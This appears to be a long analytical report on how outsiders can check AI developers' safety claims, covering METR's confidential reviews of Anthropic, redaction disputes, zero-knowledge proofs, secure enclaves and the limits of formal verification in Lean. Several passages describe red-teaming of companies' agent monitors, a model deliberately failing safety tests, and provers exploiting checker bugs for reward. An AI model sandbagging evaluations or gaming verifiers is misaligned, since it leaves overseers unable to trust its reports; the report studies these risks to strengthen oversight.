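Critics without confidential access mostly have a benchmark index to examine. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A sceptic with only these figures could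 reasonably believe that progress had sped up by much less than a factor of two.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took METR to be implying that it had a stronger case than the benchmark figures it was allowed to cite. He may be right, but METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure what to make of it. So an outsider can't tell whether reading it would raise or lower their own estimate. Mowshowitz also noted that Anthropic had redacted its analysis of bottlenecks that might stop research from accelerating further, which is the analysis anyone forecasting the next year would most want.

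### The public and private versions of the August report

METR also had the private version of Anthropic's August risk report and could compare it with what the company had told the public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes from both. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low. It then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

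The private version also contained figures for one of the company's leading indicators, from which METR calculated a 1.97-fold speed-up. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its private estimate of 1.97, which is less than 2. But nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's interval for the benchmark index alone ran from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic told the public which side of 2 it thought more likely, but not how close its estimate was to 2.

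The line matters because Anthropic's policy commits it to act when its models pass certain thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reader told only that the acceleration was "not yet" twofold would have had little reason to suspect this.

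This is probably the strongest evidence so far for giving reviewers confidential access and letting them publish. Most of the data stayed secret, yet the public learned that a sentence it had relied on expressed more certainty than the private analysis behind it. A reviewer who saw only the public report could have complained that the estimate lacked an error range, but couldn't have known what was in the private version.

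### What six people found in public documents

Confidential access is expensive and few people get it, so it is worth asking how much reviewers can do without it. The best comparison is the review by Barrett and colleagues of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which the company argued that the model wasn't capable enough at scheming to cause severe harm. Six people spent about four person-months on it, working from public documents. METR's team at Anthropic spent about

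2.5 people × 11 weeks ≈ 27 person-weeks

or roughly six person-months, so the two projects were of similar size.

The outside reviewers used the CrowdStrike outage as a counterexample to DeepMind's premise about stealth. The outage had been widely reported, so they needed no special access to find it. But they couldn't examine the threat modelling that DeepMind mentioned and didn't publish. Outsiders can't tell an argument that has no evidence from one whose evidence is unpublished.

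A careful reader of Anthropic's public reports could have made many of METR's objections just as easily. In 2025 Anthropic cited the ease of tricking Opus 4 into breaking its rules as a sign that the model couldn't carry out complex plans. METR replied that being easy to trick is almost no evidence about ability. In March 2026 METR pointed out that one part of the argument about Opus 4.6 depended on the unstated assumption that no other major AI developer was using Claude at scale. If another developer was, and had weaker safeguards, the model would have better opportunities for sabotage there.

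The mistakes that only insiders or confidential reviewers could have found were mostly factual. They include the wrong answer about training pressure, the flawed experiment and the gap between the two August reports. The survey of 16 employees is a borderline case, because the five changed answers were public but a reader had to compare two long documents to find them.

This suggests a way to divide the work on a safety case that is only partly public. The company can publish all of its reasoning and state what evidence it is withholding at each step. Outsiders can then look for faults in the reasoning and identify the missing evidence that matters most, which a confidential reviewer can examine. METR's list of assumptions from 2025 already helps with this. The questions are public even though Anthropic's answers are secret, so a critic who thinks of a better question can propose it for the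 next review.

Access also lets reviewers do experiments instead of only reading. METR's *Updates* describe two attempts to get past companies' systems for monitoring their own AI agents. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's and also found several. Neither company's own staff had found these weaknesses, so a laboratory that tests its monitor only with bad actions its own staff invented should expect to miss some too.

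### Who controls what the reviewer publishes

METR sees confidential evidence only when a company agrees to show it, and the company usually wants some control over the result. The terms have changed from one review of Anthropic to the next.

| Published | What METR reviewed | Anthropic's control over METR's text | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage report for Opus 4 and 4.1 | Review before publication, under a confidentiality agreement | No changes |
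| March 2026 | Sabotage report for Opus 4.6 | Could redact passages or veto publication | METR reworded one minor point to reveal less |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1, before release | Could review and edit a summary | METR signed off on the final text |
| October 2026 | Misalignment section of the August report | Could redact any part or veto publication | No redactions, minor changes to wording |
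| November 2026 | Acceleration of research | Could redact non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic's formal powers were narrower in November than in March, but it used them far more, probably because METR had seen far more. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal report. For the September summary, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, along with a few tests of its own. Reviewers who see little have few secrets to reveal, so a review without redactions may only mean that the reviewers had limited access.

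A company's power to veto a review is worse than a power to redact it, even if the company never uses the veto, because readers can see that a passage is missing but can't see that a review was withheld. In 2025 METR had an informal understanding that Anthropic would check for confidential information and not interfere with the conclusions about safety. By March 2026 METR wanted future agreements to allow only redactions, without a general veto. The approach it published in October 2026 lets it disclose whether a company has redacted anything and whether METR's findings depend significantly on the redacted material. Without that right, nobody outside would have known how incomplete the November evidence was.

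METR has faced the same problem with other companies. For its first Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and see non-public evidence about whether AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside the companies. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then decided which non-public evidence it could use publicly. Cotra has said that secrecy also limited the questions METR could ask for that kind of work. A company that approves evidence item by item can keep out whatever makes it look worst, and readers can't tell from the published version whether it did.

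### Whether an embedded reviewer is independent

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had brought six METR employees into its offices. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they received company equipment and could use internal tools, but that Anthropic could still require redactions of some sensitive findings. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, noted that this level of access raises questions about the oversight's independence.

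Money is less worrying. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, although Anthropic gave it free tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models. METR acknowledges that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also given it access and tokens. METR says it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could presumably afford to buy tokens.

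Reviewers who depend on a company for access have a reason to avoid upsetting it, and those who share an office with its staff for months may start to see things their way. METR's record is fairly reassuring, since it harshly criticised Anthropic's February report and Anthropic still gave it access afterwards. But that is only one reviewer and one company. If another company replaced a critical reviewer with a gentler one, the public might never hear about it.

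Keeping reviewers at a distance also has dangers. The Nimrod's independent adviser worked for a separate organisation and signed off the safety case without reading the reports. METR's people at Anthropic did look at the data. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said in remarks EconoTimes repeats from TechCrunch that an evaluator's expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. A confidential reviewer finds repeatable tests hardest to provide, because anyone repeating them needs the same access.

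A reviewer who visits several companies also becomes a good target for thieves. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public AI models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believed they hadn't obtained any sensitive information. The risk of leaks, which some companies cite as a reason for redaction, is real, and it grows as METR learns more.

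### Parliament asks for the full report

Mowshowitz suggested that the US Congress should demand the full text of the redacted November assessment, by subpoena if necessary. Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* that Byrne gave the company a week to hand over the complete report or explain each redaction.

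Anthropic did neither. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, gave one reason for all the redactions: the information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers. She wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the secrecy "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." She called this a trade-off that the company would continue to assess.

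Her answer combines the commercial and safety reasons for secrecy, and gives the committee no way to tell which applies to which passage. Either reason might justify keeping a chart secret for years if it would help a rival train a better model. It would be hard to justify hiding an employee's doubts about whether the company could control its next model for either reason. Outsiders don't know whether the redacted text contains anything like those doubts.

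Byrne (2026) replied the same day and narrowed his request, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but said Anthropic could still show it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He wrote that his committee "must have access to evidence that allows us to judge the risks".

The narrower request is much harder to refuse. Members of Parliament don't train AI models, so the report could help competitors only if the committee leaked it, and Anthropic has already accepted a similar risk with METR. The committee would need technical advisers to understand the material, and even METR's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of it. But METR could see the evidence only on terms Anthropic had agreed to. A parliamentary committee doesn't depend on Anthropic for its existence or next project, and it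 could ask why each passage had to be secret.

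## Cryptographic ways to prove a claim without showing the evidence

If Anthropic gives the committee its report, the company has to trust the members not to leak it, and the public has to trust what they say about it. Cryptographic tools reduce the need for trust on both sides. They work only on evidence that comes from running a program, so they can't help with an interview or an employee's doubts. But the invented laboratory's claim that its model failed all 200 attempts is a test score, and the laboratory could prove it without showing anyone the model or the questions.

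### Fixing the evidence in advance

The simplest tool is a hash commitment. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often 32 bytes long. Changing one character gives a completely different string, and nobody knows how to find two files that give the same string. If the laboratory publishes the hash of its test questions today and the questions next year, anyone can hash the questions and check whether the laboratory has altered them.

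A hash alone doesn't always hide what was hashed. Suppose the laboratory commits to its score before announcing it. Only 201 scores are possible, so an outsider could hash every one and look for a match. The laboratory can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it, and revealing the number when it releases the file.

The laboratory can also commit to a set of questions and reveal only some of them. It hashes each question separately, hashes the results in pairs, and keeps pairing until one hash remains, which it publishes. The hashes form a Merkle tree. To show later that a question belonged to the set, the laboratory publishes the question and the hashes that connect it to the published hash. With 200 questions, each proof takes eight hashes, or 256 bytes. A laboratory that publishes a tenth of its questions after each round of tests could use this to prove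 that they came from the original set.

### Proving a score

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, it could show that a model whose weights match one hash scores 0 on the questions that match another. The difficulty is convincing someone who can't repeat the computation.

Most of the work in a language model is multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices, and there is a quick way to check a product without redoing it. Suppose someone claims that A × B = C. The checker picks a random list of numbers r and tests whether A × (B × r) equals C × r. For example, take these matrices, with a semicolon between rows:

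A = (1, 2; 3, 4), B = (5, 6; 7, 8), C = (19, 22; 43, 50)

If r is (3, 7), both sides equal (211, 479). If a cheat changes the 50 to 51, the right-hand side becomes (211, 486), and the checker notices the mismatch. Multiplying two matrices with 5,000 rows and columns in the ordinary way takes 125 billion multiplications, while the check takes 75 million. If the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime near two billion, a wrong product passes at most about once in two billion tries.

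This check would still show the matrices to the checker. In a zero-knowledge proof, the prover first commits to the weights and the intermediate results. The checker then sees only a few combinations of these numbers, which the prover has masked with random numbers. A prover who knew r before committing could cheat, so the prover must compute r by hashing the commitments. Changing any committed number then changes r. The finished proof is a file that anyone can check later without contacting the prover.

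*zkLLMPoT* (2026) defines a proof of this kind for language models. The auditor sees the model's architecture, the test sequences, a commitment to the weights and the claimed score, while the weights stay secret. The invented laboratory would want to hide the questions too, so it could proceed like this:

1. It publishes commitments to the weights and the 200 questions, and publishes the grading program in full.
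2. It runs the model on the questions and grades the answers.
3. It publishes the score of 0 with a proof.

An outsider who checks the proof knows that the laboratory has weights and a list of 200 questions that match the commitments, and that the grading program gives the model no passes. The laboratory therefore didn't invent the score, drop awkward questions or swap in a weaker model after committing. The outsider doesn't know whether the questions have anything to do with copying weights, because 200 blank questions would give an equally valid proof.

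### What it costs to prove a large model's output

Until recently, proofs about large models were too slow to be much use. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype it built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. It proves that a committed model produced a particular reply, which is called provable inference. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) points out that users can't currently tell whether a routing service has substituted a cheaper model or an attacker has tampered with the output. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, lists other uses Anthropic has in mind, including letting regulators enforce a rule that companies serve only approved models.

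The provider commits to the weights once, which takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The provider then makes a separate proof for each request. Anthropic tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word).

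Sable, a system for somewhat smaller models, came out the same month. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, compares the two.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text proved | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Time to prove on one GPU | About 220 seconds for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
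| Size of proof | 18.78 MB for 1,024 tokens | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one core |
| Cost compared with running the model | About 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Does it hide the weights? | Yes | No |

An earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same Llama model, and checking the proof took another 17.7 hours, according to 智东西's *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026). VerInf ran on much weaker hardware, so its times aren't fairly comparable with FlashProve's. But its proof was 93.6 GB, about 5,000 times the size of FlashProve's.

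If each of the hypothetical laboratory's 200 attempts fit within 1,024 tokens, FlashProve could process them all in about half an hour on one GPU. The proofs would total 3.8 GB, and an outsider could check them in an hour. So for a short test, the time and computing resources required are not a good reason to leave the result unproven.

Copying weights to an outside server is a long test, though. The model has to issue commands to a computer, read the results and try again, which could easily take tens of thousands of tokens. The proof would also cover only the model's side of the exchange. If the computer returned a false error message that made the model give up, the proof would still be valid.

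Another gap, Solberg points out, is that a FlashProve proof by default confirms only the one token the model rates most likely to come next. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling, and it accepts a reply that someone has cut short. This last gap is serious in a safety test, because a tester could stop the model just before it succeeded. A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including the point at which the model stops. But each proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

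Both systems also prove claims about a slightly modified version of the model. Ordinary GPU arithmetic rounds numbers, and the rounding can vary with the hardware and the number of requests the GPU handles at once. FlashProve and Sable use exact whole-number arithmetic instead. On a standard set of texts, the most likely token differed between Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B and the original about 14% of the time. For FlashProve, the figure was 6.8% on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. Proving that the whole-number version scores 0 gives good evidence about the original, but doesn't prove that the original scores 0.

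Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, makes this the main objection to such systems and proposes checking the model's normal computation instead. The provider records the computation, commits to the record and proves that a random sample of steps is correct to within rounding error. If a fraction σ of the work is bad, the chance that k independent samples all miss it is

(1 − σ)^k

With the threshold σ at its default of one half and k at 105, that is about one in 4 × 10^31. But a provider who gets slightly less than half of the work wrong can pass every time. Lowering the threshold to a tenth raises the total number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the cost by about 6.6. Song aims to catch companies that save money by running a cheaper model, and the default may be strict enough for that, but it is much too lenient for a safety test, where changing a few tokens can turn a success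 into a failure.

### Running the test inside a sealed computer

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory, so that even the machine's owner can't read what is inside. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, explain how a developer and a tester who distrust each other could use one:

1. The enclave starts a program that both sides have inspected, and creates a new encryption key. The chip signs a statement about the program and the key, using a secret that its maker built in.
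2. Both sides check the signature. The developer encrypts the model's weights for the enclave, and the tester does the same with the questions and grading code.
3. The enclave runs the test and releases only the overall score.
4. The chip signs a statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model, questions and code. The enclave publishes the statement in a public log.
5. When someone later uses the model in another enclave, that enclave checks that the weights have the same hash before it answers.

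The prototype ran a small Llama model on ordinary processors because its enclaves had no GPUs. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 cost on a GPU without an enclave. Most of the extra cost came from not using a GPU, and Schnabl and colleagues expected a version with one to cost as little as 5 times the normal amount. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues put the slowdown from running a GPU in an enclave at less than 5%. For now, enclaves are far cheaper than zero-knowledge proofs.

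In return, everyone has to trust the chip's maker. Anyone who obtained the chip's built-in secret could sign a false score, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. The two sides could run the same test on chips from several makers, which would make a score harder to fake. But each extra enclave would hold a copy of the weights, so breaking into any one would be enough to steal the model.

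Trask and colleagues describe a 2024 trial by Anthropic, the UK's AI institute and OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software. They used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a biology dataset in place of real secrets. The whole process took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files and running the test took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

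The first trial with real secrets came in August 2026, when Google DeepMind let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it with unpublished questions from MLCommons, a group that runs AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tried to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore, according to *Double Blind Evals* (2026). The testers couldn't see the model's weights, and OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Google couldn't see the questions or the model's answers.

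Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, say the purpose was to stop a model from seeing the questions in advance. This is useful because leaked questions would ruin a test such as the invented laboratory's. But the enclave was in Google's own cloud, so the testers relied on the hardware to keep Google out. Flash Lite is also one of Google's smaller models. A larger model may need many GPUs working together, and Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between the GPUs could leak information.

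An enclave could supply the figure missing from the invented safety case. A tester could load 1,000 dangerous documents, the laboratory could load its secret data filter, and the enclave could report that the filter removed, say, 940 of them. Neither side would see the other's files. The laboratory would have to limit the number of tests, because a tester who got enough results could work out how the filter behaves. The result also wouldn't prove that the laboratory had used this filter on its training data.

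### Proving that a flaw exists

Security researchers have used zero-knowledge proofs to show that they know of a flaw without explaining how to exploit it. Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues (2023), in *Cheesecloth*, did this for Heartbleed, a famous flaw in old versions of the OpenSSL encryption software. Heartbleed was already public, so this was only a demonstration. Babbush and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, used the method for a new result, a way for a future quantum computer to break 256-bit elliptic curves with fewer resources than earlier designs. They published the resources it would need and a zero-knowledge proof to support the claim, but kept the design secret.

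A zero-knowledge proof hides the evidence but not the statement being proved. To prove the weaknesses they announced in December 2026 this way, Anthropic and OpenAI would have had to name the cipher, or at least a list of ciphers that included it, and they were keeping the names secret too.

### What a valid proof leaves out

If the invented laboratory's model failed all 200 attempts on purpose, the proof of its score would still be valid. A human reviewer might notice that the failures looked odd, as METR noticed that one of Anthropic's answers about training needed more detail. Someone who has only the proof can't ask a follow-up question. It helps if outsiders write the test, as they did in the Gemini trial, but everyone else then has to trust them that the questions are good.

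The laboratory also has to show that the model it tested is the one it uses. If it sold the model to the public, it could attach a proof to each reply, based on the same commitment as the test. But it wants to use the model internally, where outsiders never see the replies. It could prove a random 1% of them, which would add 72% to 94% to its GPU bill, because each proof costs 72 to 94 times as much as a normal reply. Even if the weights are the same, the model may behave differently if it has new instructions or more powerful tools, or if someone has switched off the monitor.

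The easiest way to mislead people with valid proofs is to leave out the bad results. Suppose the model's true success rate is 1.5%. It then has about a 5% chance of failing 200 attempts in a row. If the laboratory secretly tries 20 different lists of questions, the chance that at least one gives a perfect score is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

The laboratory could then publish a commitment to that list and a valid proof of the score, without mentioning the other 19. Requiring the commitment before the official test wouldn't help, because the laboratory could run tests in private first. An outside tester could prevent this by writing new questions after the laboratory has committed to the weights, and announcing the test before it runs. The laboratory could still refuse to publish a bad score, but everyone would know a result was missing.

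## What a verified proof leaves for people to read

A proof of a test score covers only the runs the laboratory chose to include. A mathematical proof about the laboratory's software could cover every possible run, and a proof assistant could check that proof without anyone reading it. But someone still has to read the theorem and decide whether it is the right one to prove.

Suppose the invented laboratory wants to prove that its model can't copy its weights to an outside server. The weights take up 800 gigabytes. The engineers put a gateway program between the model and the internet, and allow the model to send out one megabyte per work session. They decide to prove that the remaining allowance never falls below zero. Here is the theorem in Lean, with its complete proof:

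```lean
theorem weights_stay_inside (s : Session) :
    0 ≤ limit - s.bytesSent :=
  Nat.zero_le _
```

Lean accepts the proof, but the theorem is worthless. Both quantities are natural numbers, which can't be negative, so Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0. If a session sends out all 800 gigabytes, Lean calculates the remaining allowance as 0, and 0 ≤ 0 is true. The theorem therefore holds for every gateway, including one that blocks nothing. Someone who knows a little Lean could easily miss this, because the same formula would be correct in ordinary arithmetic.

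Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, argue that a safety proof moves the risk to four other failures, which the proof can't rule out: the specification may miss the harm, the description may not match the real system, the checker may accept something that isn't a proof, and the underlying theory may contradict itself.

### Theorems that do not mean what their authors intended

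Mathematicians make mistakes like the laboratory's quite often. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, started at Google DeepMind. Its maintainers have corrected 291 statements that didn't express what their authors meant, or about one for every 26 in the collection. The true number is probably higher, since this counts only the mistakes somebody found. These mistakes occurred even though someone who knows both Lean and the relevant mathematics has to review every contribution.

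In 140 of the 291 cases, the person translating the statement had misrepresented it, for instance by leaving out a condition. Another 103 came from subtleties in how Lean represents numbers and operations. One definition was meant to pick out polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as 3x² + 5x + 1. It required the coefficient of every power of x to be odd. But Lean also gives this polynomial a coefficient of 0 for x³ and every higher power, and 0 is even. No polynomial could satisfy the definition, so anyone could have proved any claim about "every polynomial with odd coefficients".

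Sometimes a faithful translation reproduces a mistake in the original problem. Erdős Problem 728, one of many left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, is to find numbers a, b and n such that a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, even though a + b exceeds n by more than a given multiple of log n. (Here n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n.) The original wording allows a trivial answer. If a equals n, both products are n! × b!, and b can be as large as needed to meet the log n condition. The maintainers added an upper limit on a + b to rule this out.

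In January 2026, Erdős Problem #728 became the first Erdős problem that people recognised as solved by AI on its own, according to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026). A proof checker's kernel would also have accepted the silly answer that the original wording allowed. Only a person who knew what Erdős meant to ask could have said that this answer didn't count.

Machines can help find such mistakes. The maintainers of the collection regularly run DeepMind's AlphaProof on it to look for proofs and disproofs, and when people inspect the results, they mostly find badly written statements. For *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) wrote programs that look for typical faults, such as subtraction that might stop at zero. They ran them on 13 versions of five collections used to test AI provers, about 10,000 problems in total. The programs raised 4,833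 warnings, many of which may be false alarms or duplicates. But in 398 cases they produced a machine-checked proof that something was wrong, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem or a set of conditions that nothing could meet.

A program like this would probably have flagged the laboratory's subtraction, but it couldn't have determined whether one megabyte per session was a sensible limit.

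### Extra assumptions

An axiom is a statement that a proof assistant accepts without proof. Lean lets users add their own, and anyone who adds the axiom "this gateway is safe" can prove in one line that the gateway is safe. Users can have honest reasons to add an axiom, such as to use a famous theorem that nobody has yet formalised. But Rute (2025), writing on the Lean community's forum, warned that every added axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

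Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, so a careful reader will notice an added one. A condition written into the theorem's statement is easier to overlook because it doesn't appear in that list. In the summer of 2026 a mathematician asked the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol to formalise a paper, later published as *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026). On 1 August the formalisation exposed gaps in the original arguments that several separate AI reviews had missed, and the model repaired them. But on 9 August, comparing the formalisation with the manuscript showed that two branches of the main theorem still relied on extra conditions that nobody had derived from the paper's assumptions.

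Every step of that first version could have been valid, but it proved a weaker theorem than the one in the paper, and nobody noticed until somebody compared the two. A safety theorem with an extra condition, such as "if no other program uses the network", might be true but useless in the same way.

### Bugs in the proof assistant

A proof assistant has a soundness bug if its kernel can accept a proof of a false statement. One such proof makes it possible to prove any statement, because in ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction. Lean had several of these bugs in the summer of 2026.

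On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. The disproof contained no visible gaps, according to the Lean developers' account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean accepted it, and so did Nanoda, a separately written checker. But the disproof was invalid. It exploited a bug in how Lean's kernel handled certain data types, together with an unrelated bug in Nanoda. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) adds that the kernel bug could also get past Comparator, the tool the developers recommend for checking proofs from people one doesn't trust. The developers published a fix within an hour of receiving a report on 28 July.

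In September the developers fixed three more bugs that allowed false proofs, all reported by a researcher at OpenAI who had used the company's internal models to look for them. Two were in the kernel. The third was in the software that runs the kernel, and exploiting it required a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. The checker Nanoda also accepted one of the false proofs, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), though another checker, lean4lean, probably didn't have the same bug.

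Software outside the kernel can mislead people too. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows Lean appearing to accept a very short proof of a theorem that took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. The trick relied on a function that cuts up strings of text. The function's running code didn't match its mathematical description, so Lean could use one to derive a statement that was false of the other.

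The Lean developers say the September bugs needed deliberately constructed input. The bugs matter "when checking proofs that arrive from an untrusted source", and an ordinary mathematician would be very unlikely to run into one by accident. But people should treat an AI that writes a proof of its own safety as an untrusted source, even if it isn't malicious. If developers reward a model whenever a checker accepts its proofs, it may learn to fool the checker. Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect such models to "find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". The researchers report that at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on a bug that let a Lean command report success without a properly checked theorem.

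These bugs are still the least worrying problem with verified proofs. People who have never heard of the gateway can find and fix a bug in Lean, and anyone can run an old proof through a repaired kernel or a third checker. But running another checker would not reveal that the laboratory chose the wrong theorem.

### What testers found in verified software

Programmers have used machine-checked proofs on real software for about twenty years, so there is some evidence about where the remaining bugs are.

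In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues describe three years of testing compilers, the programs that turn human-written code into processor instructions. Their tool, Csmith, generated random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled code and compared the outputs. If one compiler's code gave a different output from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong. One version of the popular compiler GCC, for example, produced code that treated 1 as greater than 255.

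The testers reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that its output behaves like the original program. A later study counted eleven of the bugs in CompCert, but the wrong code came from parts that the proof didn't cover. The testers found no bugs in the part that rearranges a program to make it faster, where all the other compilers had them. *A clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes the testers calling this "striking". By early 2011, about six years of processor time spent on testing had turned up no wrong code from CompCert's development version.

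The later study, *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar and found 16 bugs. All three are verified research prototypes that keep copies of data on several computers.

| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code linking the system to the network and disk | 11 | Chapar assumed that the network never lost or repeated a message, but used a network protocol that can do both |
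| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed the system to carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool approved programs that asserted false statements |
| The verified protocols | 0 | None in more than eight months of searching |

The absence of protocol bugs is impressive because the protocols that keep such copies consistent are notoriously hard to program. Fonseca and colleagues found 12 protocol bugs in one year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems. They warn against comparing the totals because the unverified systems were much larger and had many more users.

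The bug in IronFleet's specification shows that a program can pass verification without doing what programmers expect. If a customer's computer sends a payment request, gets no reply and sends it again, most programmers expect the system to pay once. IronFleet had code to ignore repeated requests, but Fonseca and colleagues disabled it by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness didn't include this property. They added a comment to the code explaining this. Both sides had a reasonable view, but a bank that had heard only that IronFleet was "verified" would not have known that this property was in dispute.

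The same trick is a good test of any specification. The engineers could sabotage the program and check whether the proof still succeeds. If they had replaced the laboratory's gateway with one that let everything out, they could still have proved the theorem about the allowance, and they would have known that something was wrong with the specification.

### How seL4 publishes its assumptions

The best model for a readable safety proof is probably seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what all the other programs can do. Its developers have a machine-checked proof that its C code does what the specification requires, and for some processors the proof extends to the binary code that the machine runs. They also publish a list of everything they assume. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, it includes:

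- about 340 lines of code written directly in a processor's own language (for ARM chips)
- about 1,200 lines that start the system up
- hardware that works as described and that nobody has tampered with
- no device that can write directly to memory and misbehaves
- for the proof that secrets don't leak, no way for information to escape that is missing from the mathematical model

The developers say that the last assumption is false. One program can sometimes learn another's secrets by measuring how long operations take, and the proof doesn't cover this. About one part of the proof that concerns memory, they write that "you have to trust us that we got all necessary conditions". In general, they advise anyone worried about the proof to "be worried about the assumptions".

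Attackers can also use a list like this to decide where to look. But somebody who wants to put seL4 in a drone can read it in ten minutes, without understanding any of the proof, and realise that the drone's camera writes directly to memory. In the slides *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, Andronick warns users that downloading seL4 doesn't mean they have a verified kernel, because the proof covers only some configurations.

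### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to do for AI what the seL4 developers did for their kernel. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches with three parts:

- a **world model**, which is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings
- a **safety specification**, which defines which effects are acceptable
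- a **verifier**, which produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model

The guarantee has to be quantitative, but it doesn't have to be absolute. For example, it could be a proof that the chance of a certain accident is below one in a million per year.

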